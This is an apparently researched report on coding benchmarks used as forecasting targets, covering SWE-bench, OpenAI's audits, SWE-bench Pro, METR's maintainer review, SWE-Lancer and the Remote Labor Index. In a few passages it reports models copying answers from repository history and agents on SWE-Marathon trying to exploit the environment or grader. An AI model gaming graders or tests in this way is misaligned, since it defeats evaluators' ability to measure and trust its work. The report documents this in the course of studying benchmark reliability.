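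The AI Futures Project announced the 2026 survey on 17 January, in a post by Lifland. The survey covered benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion. Besides METR's doubling time, it included the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 37 benchmarks, according to Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*. The public opinion item changed as well as the software item. The new opinion measure is the share of Americans who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks minus the share who think the opposite, according to Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*.

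The AI Futures Project said it had focused on "the developments that we think are most important to track", but it did not explain why METR's measure replaced SWE-bench Verified. Saturation is a plausible reason this time. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, and Epoch AI found that the many models it had run had together solved only 87% of the problems. A Manifold trader had already pointed out that the chance of a score above 90% depended on whether about 3% or 7% of the benchmark's questions were faulty, so another year's forecasts might have reflected people's views on faulty questions more than their views on AI.

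The authors also had a use for the new number in their model of when AI will reach a milestone they call the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The original version of the model relied on METR's time horizons. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5 and 4 months, respectively. This was one reason Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The doubling time affected this forecast in a way that a few more points on SWE-bench Verified did not.

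METR's measure is also easier to relate to work. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra calls it the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive, because it expresses difficulty as the time a human expert would need. A reader who has never seen the benchmark can understand "tasks that take an engineer five hours." Cotra works at METR, so she is not neutral, but her argument doesn't depend on her position.

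A doubling time is harder to interpret than a time horizon. On Manifold, a trader who expected a horizon of 19 to 24 hours at the end of 2026 had to ask which doubling time that implied. Another trader explained that the doubling time depended on results throughout the year as well as the final one, and defended this approach by saying that a single measurement might be a fluke.

Later in 2026, the survey's authors were again looking for other measures. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls the time horizon method "serviceable" but says it has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The authors now also consider coding uplift, or how much faster engineers work with AI, which is closer to the outcome.

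### Where "migration" overstates the change

Question writers kept using old indicators as they added new ones. The competition-level question from 2021 was still open in late 2025 and is scheduled to close in 2081. The IOI question opened in 2022 and ran alongside the first SWE-bench questions before resolving to a date in February 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute moved from a contest benchmark in November 2025 to METR's time horizon five months later, without a repository benchmark in between. SWE-bench Verified also stayed in use. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gives an 85% probability that a frontier system will score over 90% on it by the end of August 2026.

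Several of the newer questions are also copies of each other. AI Digest's SWE-bench question appeared in its survey, on Manifold and on Metaculus, but it reflects a single decision by one group. Counting it three times would make the turn to repositories look more widespread than it was.

Forecasters did not move to repository-level questions in large numbers either. The Metaculus question on SWE-bench attracted 25 people, compared with 139 for the competition-level question and 489 for RyanBeck's question on winning a Codeforces contest. The figure of 489 is probably inflated, because that question was part of the ACX 2024 Prediction Contest, a tournament linked to the blog Astral Codex Ten. On Manifold, 51 traders bet on the SWE-bench Verified question and 63 on METR's doubling time.

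AI Digest's survey, which had 421 respondents, is the main exception. But they answered the questions they were given, so their number reflects interest in the survey as a whole, not a preference for SWE-bench over contests. The evidence for a change of targets is therefore mostly about a small group of question writers.

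## SWE-bench and its successors as forecast targets

SWE-bench tests whether an AI system can fix real problems reported in open-source software projects. Most forecast questions about repository-level tasks use either the original benchmark or SWE-bench Verified, a subset that software developers screened to remove unfair tasks. By June 2026, the best published score on Verified was 95.5%. OpenAI, which helped create Verified, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 after finding faults in many of its hardest tasks.

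### One task, step by step

Software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, keep lists of bug reports and feature requests, called issues. Someone who wants to resolve an issue submits a proposed change to the code, called a pull request. If the project's maintainers approve the change, they merge it into the main version.

To build SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests on the code before and after each change, and kept only pull requests for which at least one test went from failing to passing. After they removed those that caused installation or runtime errors, 2,294 tasks remained.

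One task comes from an issue in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The function kernS, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it uses a variable before giving it a value. The AI system receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the codebase from before the human fix. The average task has a 195-word issue and a codebase of about 438,000 lines, so the system has to find the fault as well as repair it.

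The system's edits make up a patch. For kernS, the patch might set the variable earlier or change the line that relies on it. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the system has not seen:

- Some tests failed on the old code and must now pass. Here, the new test enters the text from the issue and checks that kernS returns the right expression.
- Other tests passed on the old code and must keep passing, which shows that the patch has not broken anything else.

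The patch gets credit only if it passes every test in both groups. OpenAI presents the kernS task as a good one because its test checks exactly what the issue describes, but many of the original tasks were less fair.

### The Full, Lite and Verified sets

In the first results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. The models could not explore the code themselves. A search program chose files for them by matching words in the issue. At one typical setting, in almost half of the tasks, it found none of the files that needed editing.

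In March 2024 the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks that are cheaper to run and easier to solve than the full benchmark. According to SWE-bench, Lite excludes tasks whose human fix touched more than one file or made more than three separate edits, and tasks whose tests check error messages.

Verified followed in August 2024, with the different purpose of removing tasks that a competent programmer might fail through no fault of their own. OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from the full set. Three developers rated each task's issue text and tests on a scale from 0 to 3, and any rating of 2 or 3 excluded the task. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issue texts and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the sample, leaving about 540 tasks. OpenAI kept as many of the most time-consuming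 tasks as possible and drew the rest at random to reach 500. Even so, the reviewers estimated that only 45 of the 500 would take a developer more than an hour, while 196 would take less than 15 minutes.

A forecast depends heavily on which SWE-bench set it uses. On 5 August 2024, the top score was 20% on the full set and 43% on Lite. GPT-4o scored 16% on the full set and 33.2% on Verified. Its score was also higher on Verified among tasks of similar estimated length, so the difference did not come only from a larger share of easy tasks.

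The table shows the scores since 2023. R&D World (2026) compiled the figures for Anthropic's 2026 models from the system cards the company publishes with its releases.

| Date | System | Set | Score | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | Full | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| March 2024 | SWE-agent | Full | 12.47% | SWE-bench's authors |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | 33.2% | OpenAI |
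| End of 2025 | Best published score | Verified | 80.9% | Cited by OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Verified | 93.9% | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Verified | 95.0% | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Verified | 95.5% | Anthropic |

At least one of the recent scores has outside support. Vals AI, which runs its own model tests, also measured 95.0% for Fable 5, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

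### OpenAI's audit of Verified

Progress on Verified slowed in late 2025, when the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

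The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 audited tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for things the issue did not mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

One task with narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request to make pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program's structure, read type hints, which are notes in the code that give a value's expected type, such as text. The programmer who originally resolved the issue wrote a new function named get_annotation, and the test file imports it by that name, which does not appear in the issue. If a model writes a function that does the same job but names it read_type_hint, pyreverse draws the right diagram. However, the test file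 does not load because Python cannot find get_annotation, so the model gets no credit.

A SymPy task has the opposite fault. The original pull request fixed three issues in one function, but the task's description covers only one. The tests check all three, so models often make the requested fix and still fail.

OpenAI's screening process missed these faults, even though OpenAI had considered it overly strict. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, where faults would be expected to be more common. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of all tasks in Verified. Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

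Mythos 5's later score of 95.5% means that it failed only about 23 of the 500 tasks on average, so it must have passed at least 59 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty. Newer models may be better at predicting what a project's developers would have written, and they may also have been exposed to the answers.

OpenAI's second finding supports the idea that the models had seen at least some of the tasks. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the human fix or specific wording from the issue for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had the answers, another model checked that it had not given too much away in the strongest examples. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned a feature that the project added later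 and that the hidden tests required.

This is good evidence of contamination, but it does not show how many points contamination added. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks each model had memorized, and a model might have solved some of those tasks without having memorized the fix. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development.

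That conclusion seems too strong. In R&D World's table, four Anthropic models rank in the same order on Verified as on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with different tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on Verified and 69.2% on Pro, while Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and 80.3%. This agreement would be surprising if Verified scores reflected only memory. However, all four models come from one company, and Pro has its own problems.

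Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, has disputed parts of this criticism. In an April 2026 comment on the Hacker News thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, he agreed that Verified was saturated, at 93.9%, but said that systems with lower scores still had room to improve. In a later post, Press (2026) rejected the argument that public data makes SWE-bench invalid, noting that scores started near zero even though the answers were already online. Jimenez and colleagues similarly found that most early models did about equally well on issues from before and after 2023. But neither point rules out contamination in 2026, because larger models may remember more of their training data and developers have since trained heavily on this kind of task.

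### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, had released this benchmark in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download the tasks |
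| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale keeps the tasks and results private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 startups' private codebases | Scale publishes only the results |

The tasks are larger than those in Verified. Scale excluded fixes of ten lines or fewer, and the average human fix changes 107 lines across four files. In Verified, 161 of the 500 fixes change only one or two lines. No project contributes more than 100 tasks, which limits the advantage of being good at one codebase.

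Scale tried to prevent contamination by choosing open-source projects with "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. It reasoned that companies would avoid training on such code for legal reasons. This is a weaker safeguard than secrecy, since the code is still online and AI developers could still train on it. The commercial set is better protected against contamination because its codebases are private. Scores on it were lower, with GPT-5 scoring 14.9% compared with 23.1% on the public set, but that may be because the private codebases are harder.

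To avoid unfair tests, people rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements and, where necessary, named the functions that the tests expect. In the pylint example, this would have meant telling the model to call its function get_annotation. These additions make the tasks somewhat less realistic. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks test whether a model can carry out a detailed specification, not whether it can interpret an ambiguous request.

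Other organizations adopted SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

Scores on Pro then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, by OpenAI's count. Not all of that increase came from better models. The starting figure was Scale's first result for GPT-5, but the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* now lists GPT-5 at 41.8% on its high reasoning setting. Scale has also loosened its limits for most runs, from 50 turns and a capped cost to 250 turns and no cost cap. GPT-5's gain of 18.5 points, which didn't involve a newer model, is about a third of the whole increase.

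The highest reported score on SWE-bench Pro also depends on the source. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5 is 80.3%, while the highest score on Scale's leaderboard is 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The leaderboard does not include Anthropic's newest models. A question about "the best score on SWE-bench Pro" could therefore have two answers almost 19 points apart.

### The second audit and the copied answers

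In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter examined the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

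Some of the faults had also appeared in Verified, such as overly strict tests and prompts that omitted requirements. Some prompts were actively misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

Other tests were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent pipeline put the figure at 4.1%. Lenient tests raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, so the share of broken tasks does not show whether a published score is too high or too low.

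The reviewers looked only at the tasks the filter had flagged, so they may have missed faults in the other 445. But they knew that every task they reviewed was under suspicion, which may have made them more likely to find fault. The engineers first judged each task from its description, tests and human fix, but they could then consult the pipeline's analysis, so the two counts are not fully independent.

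Before OpenAI published this audit, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had found another problem. Some models had copied the correct solution from the repository's record of past changes instead of solving the task. In mid-June the firm replaced Pro in its index of coding agents with DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve. The switch raised OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, moving it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

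This kind of cheating is easier to prevent than contamination. Epoch AI deletes the record of later changes before running Verified. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on a model for scientific work, describes a similar change to the official Pro environment.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in both audits. By June 2026, Anthropic's best model led GPT-5.5 on Pro, 80.3% to 58.6%, so OpenAI stood to benefit from discrediting Pro. But the first audit criticized a benchmark OpenAI had helped create and exposed contamination in OpenAI's own models. Anyone can check the pylint example against the public code, and Artificial Analysis reached its decision about Pro independently. The individual faults are therefore easier to trust than the overall percentages, which depend on how strict OpenAI's reviewers were.

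Scale Labs' leaderboard page still presents Pro as a rigorous test and includes no response to the audit. Scale had made some repairs before the audit. The news list in Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* records that in February 2026 Scale removed outdated tests, including some that required the year to be 2025, and others it had included by mistake.

### Would maintainers accept the patches?

A patch can pass a fair test and still have problems a maintainer cares about, such as being hard to read or breaking something that nobody wrote a test for. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four active maintainers from three of the projects in Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch or request changes. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024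 and September 2025, and METR did not tell the maintainers which patches were AI-written.

Maintainers can disagree about good patches, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68%, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

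After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' scores under maintainer review were on average 24 percentage points lower than their SWE-bench scores, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. Poor code quality was a common reason for rejection, especially for GPT-5, but some patches also broke other code or did not fix the problem.

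METR then calculated each model's 50% time horizon under both standards, using the screeners' estimates of how long each task would take a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes if passing the tests counted as success and about 8 minutes if the maintainer had to accept the patch. GPT-5's fell from 39 minutes to 2.

The exact horizons are less reliable than the size of the gap. Most tasks in Verified are short, and the time estimates are broad ranges such as 15 minutes to an hour, so METR sometimes had to extrapolate beyond the data. METR also could not tell whether the gap was growing. Scores appeared to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly under maintainer review, but this difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

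The comparison was also harder on the models than real work would be, because each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after the maintainer comments. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the code-quality problems. But METR also made the comparison easier by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests, even though real projects often require tests. The study covers one scaffold and no model from 2026, so its figures may not hold for systems that now score 95%.

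The study seems to conflict with OpenAI's first audit because the two groups examined different things. OpenAI's reviewers considered whether a test could reject some correct solution, and they found many that do. METR's maintainers judged patches that models had actually written, and a patch can be wrong even if the test is unfair. When they looked at failed patches for 27 tasks, which were not a random sample, they found only one task where the tests had rejected a patch they would have accepted. For a forecaster, this means that a single score can understate what models can do on the hardest tasks and overstate how much of their work a project would accept.

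### What developers report now

Developers have not settled on a single replacement. Anthropic's June 2026 system card still included both Verified and Pro, along with Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks. On Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3%, GPT-5.5 83.4% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Because three of the four models are within two points, the answer to a question about which developer leads could depend on small differences in the test setup. For example, the GPT-5.5 result came from OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, and Anthropic copied its competitors' figures from their publications rather than rerunning the tests.

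According to Digital Applied (2026), 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench attempts triggered a safety refusal, after which the older Opus 4.8 took over the task. The published score therefore reflects both models. It fairly measures the product customers use, but a forecast question about what Fable 5 itself can do would need the score without the handovers.

Some newer benchmarks are much further from saturation. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic reports scores of 29.3% for Fable 5 and 13.4% for Opus 4.8 on FrontierCode Diamond, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) introduces 20 very long tasks, on which agents process an average of 27 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. The best agents solve fewer than 30% of them. In 13.8% of attempts, agents tried to exploit the environment or the grader instead of doing the work, and the benchmark includes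 several layers of checks to prevent this. Its small size is another weakness. Each task is worth five percentage points, so one faulty grader could decide a close forecast question.

Fresh tasks are another defence against contamination, as in live programming contests. Jimenez and colleagues designed their collection process to let people keep adding new issues with little manual work. Several later benchmarks automate collection on a much larger scale. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, lists SWE-rebench, which has more than 21,000 tasks from 3,468 projects. But the original SWE-bench was also collected automatically, and OpenAI's developers rejected 68% of the tasks they reviewed from it. Without similar screening, a newer set could have many of the same faults. Changing the tasks also makes scores harder to compare over time,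 since this month's tasks may be easier than last month's.

SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Multimodal uses issues that include images. Press said in April 2026 that neither was saturated. The SWE-bench site now lists 480 Multimodal tasks, whereas the survey gives 517, so a question on that set should specify the version. The SWE-bench team has also released CodeClash, which gives models goals to pursue instead of specific tasks, and ProgramBench, which tests whether models can write a useful program from scratch.

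Private tasks are less likely to end up in training data, but outsiders cannot inspect them for faults. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in Pro's public set because Scale had published them, but nobody outside Scale can check the held-out set. After its first audit, OpenAI pointed to an alternative, its GDPval benchmark, in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. Human grading avoids tests that require one particular function name, but it is expensive, and reviewers can be inconsistent. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human fixes that their projects had merged, so a score based on human grading is hard to interpret without a similar baseline for human work.

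## Freelance payouts as a forecast target

On SWE-bench, a one-line fix adds as much to a model's score as a large new feature. Freelance jobs can instead be weighted by the price a client has put on each one. A score in dollars is also easy to explain to people who have never seen a coding benchmark. In February 2025, OpenAI released SWE-Lancer, the best-known test of this kind, and asked whether AI models could earn $1 million from freelance software engineering.

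### How SWE-Lancer works

Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark*, describe over 1,400 tasks from the freelance site Upwork, with real payouts of $1 million in total. There are two kinds:

- In coding tasks, the model has to fix a bug or build a feature. Payouts range from $50 for a small fix to $32,000 for a large feature.
- In managerial tasks, the model reads competing technical proposals and picks one. It earns the money if it makes the same choice as the manager on the original job.

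Coding tasks are set up like those in SWE-bench. However, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the grader runs end-to-end tests, which operate the application in a browser as a user would. A test for a broken expense form, for example, might enter an amount, click "save" and check the total on the next page. It would pass any working patch, whatever the model named its functions, so it avoids one of the faults in SWE-bench's tests. Software engineers wrote the tests by hand, and reviewers checked each set three times.

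OpenAI publicly released part of the benchmark, SWE-Lancer Diamond. Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, a page in a public library of AI tests, describes all the Diamond tasks as jobs on the code of one company, Expensify. This makes them less varied than the phrase "freelance software engineering" suggests.

Diamond originally had 237 coding tasks and 265 managerial ones, worth $500,800 together. The best model in the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned $208,050, or 42% of the money. These combined totals are a poor measure of how well a model writes code, because managerial tasks are much easier. GPT-4o solved 37.0% of them but only 8.0% of the coding tasks. On a managerial task with four proposals, a random guess would be right a quarter of the time.

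OpenAI revised the tasks in July 2025 to run without an internet connection, because relying on one had been a major cause of varying results. The revised Diamond set has 198 coding tasks, 39 fewer than before. Inspect Evals has since excluded three more because of faults.

### How prices weight the score

If task *i* has price *p* and *s* is 1 when the model solves it and 0 when it fails, the share of the money earned is:

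Share earned = Σ *pᵢsᵢ* / Σ *pᵢ*

Consider an invented benchmark with four tasks and two models:

| Task | Price | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a menu label | $100 | Solved | Failed |
| Repair a date filter | $200 | Solved | Failed |
| Speed up a search page | $300 | Solved | Failed |
| Add video calls | $5,400 | Failed | Solved |
| **Share of tasks** | | 75% | 25% |
| **Share of money** | | 10% | 90% |

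Model A solves most of the tasks but earns only $600 of the $6,000. If it solved the video task on half of its runs, its share of the money would vary between 10% and 100% from run to run, while its share of tasks would vary only between 75% and 100%. A faulty test on that task could have the same effect. A standard formula for weighted samples, (Σ*p*)² / Σ*p*², where *p* is a task's price, gives the number of equally priced tasks that would measure average success about as precisely. Here the result is 1.2, so the benchmark is hardly more precise than a single task.

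SWE-Lancer has far more tasks, but its prices are also very uneven. One $32,000 feature makes up 3.2% of the total value, as much as 640 fixes at $50 each. Revelo, a company with its own small set of freelance tasks, avoids this problem by recording the price of each job but weighting all jobs equally.

The scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) show how differently a dollar scale can rank models. The SWE-Lancer figures cover only the coding tasks in Diamond:

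| Model | SWE-Lancer earnings | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $112,000 | 74.9% |
| o3 | $86,000 | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | $75,000 | 71.0% |
| o4-mini | $66,000 | 68.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | $34,000 | 54.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $31,000 | 23.6% |

GPT-4.1 scored more than twice as high as its mini version on SWE-bench Verified but earned only $3,000 more on SWE-Lancer, a gap that one or two large jobs could explain. In contrast, o3 and o4-mini were one point apart on Verified but $20,000 apart on SWE-Lancer. Some of these differences may reflect real skills that Verified doesn't measure. But each model had one attempt per problem, and OpenAI warned in the system card that results may vary significantly between runs.

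### Scores after GPT-5

Six months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reported SWE-Lancer scores as percentages instead of dollars. On the Diamond coding tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 81.4%, GPT-5.2-Codex 76.0% and GPT-5.2 74.6%. OpenAI did not specify whether these are shares of the tasks or of the money. None of them matches a whole number of tasks out of 198, so they may be shares of the money, averages over several runs or results on a different number of tasks. Comparing them with GPT-5's $112,000 requires knowing the total value of the coding tasks in the revised set.

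Reporting on SWE-Lancer seems to have lapsed since that post in February 2026. OpenAI had already been using the benchmark less. It listed SWE-Lancer among the tests of AI self-improvement in GPT-5's system card but left it out of that part of GPT-5.2's card.

The change of units also makes mistakes more likely. LLM Stats' *SWE-Lancer (IC-Diamond subset)* lists GPT-5 first with 100%, ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex, probably because the aggregator mishandled the dollar figure. Anyone resolving a question from that page would have concluded that GPT-5, an August 2025 model, had solved the whole benchmark.

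### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether AI can complete whole freelance projects. According to Epoch AI, the index has 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. They include web apps and data analysis, but also architecture, video and audio. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, says the median project takes about 11.5 hours and pays $200.

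The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good. Every project counts equally. Weighting them by price would change the result considerably, because a few are expensive. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the projects' total value at $144,000, so the average price is $600, three times the median.

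In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, plus realistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety considered Claude Fable 5's ring much better than earlier models' attempts but still unprofessional, partly because the prongs holding the stone were crude.

At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 2.1% and GPT-5 had 1.7%, according to UNU's *Beyond the Hype*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 the highest rate was 15.8%, for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The best result rose from six of the 240 projects to 38. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for the July result. The two figures differ by less than one project, but the outcome of a forecast question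 with a 16% threshold would have depended on which one the resolver used.

Part of the rise may come from better test conditions. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety used stronger scaffolds and allowed up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent, which criticized the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The center found that this second agent improved results but did not publish the size of the improvement.

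Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the center also tried an automated judge. It set the judge's threshold using earlier models, for which people had accepted 3.3% of projects. On newer models, the judge was far too generous:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge still ranked models in nearly the same order as people did. But if a forecast question had allowed automated grading, GPT-5.5 could have received a higher score than Fable 5 got from human evaluators. In one project that shows why grading is difficult, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom and submitted it with a malformed 3D model. A judge would have to open the 3D file in the right software to notice the flaw.

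### Why the two measures differ

GPT-5.2 scored 74.6% on SWE-Lancer's coding tasks but 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, although both sets of tasks come from paid freelance work.

Human evaluation probably explains only a small part of this. In METR's study of SWE-bench patches, maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. If reviewers rejected a similar share of GPT-5.2's passing SWE-Lancer solutions, its score would fall to about 37%.

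Project length doesn't seem to explain much either. When the Center for AI Safety grouped its projects by how long they took professionals, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The center therefore decided against calculating time horizons from the index, since that method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI.

The kind of work matters more. Agents can finish in minutes some coding projects that would take a person hours, but they can't yet transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Many projects also require graphical programs for design, video or 3D modelling, and the center considers operating such software one of the agents' weakest skills. SWE-Lancer's tasks are all for one company and involve only changing code or choosing between proposals.

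A whole project also has more ways to fail. The bathroom project, for example, required a floor plan, several furniture layouts and realistic images. If a project has five parts and an agent does each one acceptably 70% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole project 17% of the time.

Contamination may have raised the SWE-Lancer scores too. The Diamond tasks had been public since February 2025, and they come from an open-source project.

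The index is therefore a poor measure of programming ability. An AI system could complete every software project in it and still have a low automation rate because it can't do other work, such as animating advertisements. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, treat it as a benchmark of non-coding work. They expect progress on it to correlate with practical usefulness, but they don't think a high score would show that AI could automate whole digital professions, because the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained.

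### Forecast questions on paid work

Few forecast questions use either measure. Manifold's question *Will SotA on SWE-Lancer (Diamond) reach 400K USD (80%) in 2025?* had only four traders by July 2025, when its probability was 50%. The $400K target was 80% of the money in the original Diamond set.

OpenAI's revision that month made the target harder to reach because it removed coding tasks while the $400,000 threshold stayed the same. If the 39 removed tasks had been worth $60,000, for example, a model would have needed to earn 91% of the remaining money. The criteria had no rule for changes to the task set.

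The market's rules also required a combined total for coding and managerial tasks, but OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 covered only coding. Without a credible report of $400,000 or more, the market had to resolve NO. It could therefore resolve NO even if a model was good enough to reach the target, because nobody had run the full test and published the result.

Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* has better rules. It matches an item in AI Digest's 2026 survey and resolves on the highest automation rate that Scale AI or the Center for AI Safety has officially reported by the end of 2026. It also has a successor clause for a new version of comparable scope. In February 2026, with 20 traders, the market gave these probabilities:

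| Best score by the end of 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6% |
| 10–20% | 20% |
| 20–30% | 24% |
| 30–40% | 18% |
| 40–50% | 11% |
| 50% or more | 22% |

The July result of 15.8% ruled out only the lowest band, since the highest score to date can't fall. Linear growth at the average rate since launch would bring the score to about 26% by the end of December, while exponential growth would bring it to about 63%. Neither projection is reliable, because the test conditions changed between the two measurements, but the traders were right to expect a large increase from scores in the low single digits.

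### Do payouts measure economic value?

A freelance payout shows that someone wanted the work enough to pay for it, which puzzles and benchmarks with invented prices don't show. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), a benchmark inspired by *SWE-Lancer*, uses estimated prices for over 1,100 tasks, with an average of about $306. These figures imply a total of around $340,000, but the paper gives roughly $1.6 million. Outsiders can at least check such totals against actual payments when the work was really paid for.

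But a payment is only a rough guide to what the work was worth. A client might pay $200 to repair a checkout page that was losing $10,000 a day, or $5,000 for a feature that nobody uses. Payments also depend on freelancers' rates. The projects in the Remote Labor Index cost an average of about $24 per hour of work, and a design agency would have charged more for the same projects without making them any more useful to the client.

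When a model "earns" money on SWE-Lancer, no client receives anything, because a freelancer has already done the job. The model also skips finding the client, agreeing on a price and working out what an unclear request means, so its score may overstate how well it would do as a freelancer. The score may also understate this, because a real client might ask for a small correction to work that the benchmark counts as a failure.

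SWE-Lancer's totals also exclude the cost of running the model. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, three-quarters of the median price. An agent that used its full budget would save the client only a quarter of the price on a median-priced project, and would cost $50 more than the client had paid for a $100 project.

Finally, the prices in these benchmarks stay fixed even if AI changes the market. Suppose a model can do a $500 job for $5 and competition pushes the price down to $20. The benchmark would still credit the model with $500, 25 times what a client would now pay. Clients might also order many more jobs at the lower price, which the score wouldn't show either. A total based on old prices therefore becomes a worse measure of how much money AI could make as AI gets better at this work.

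## How a task-completion time horizon is measured

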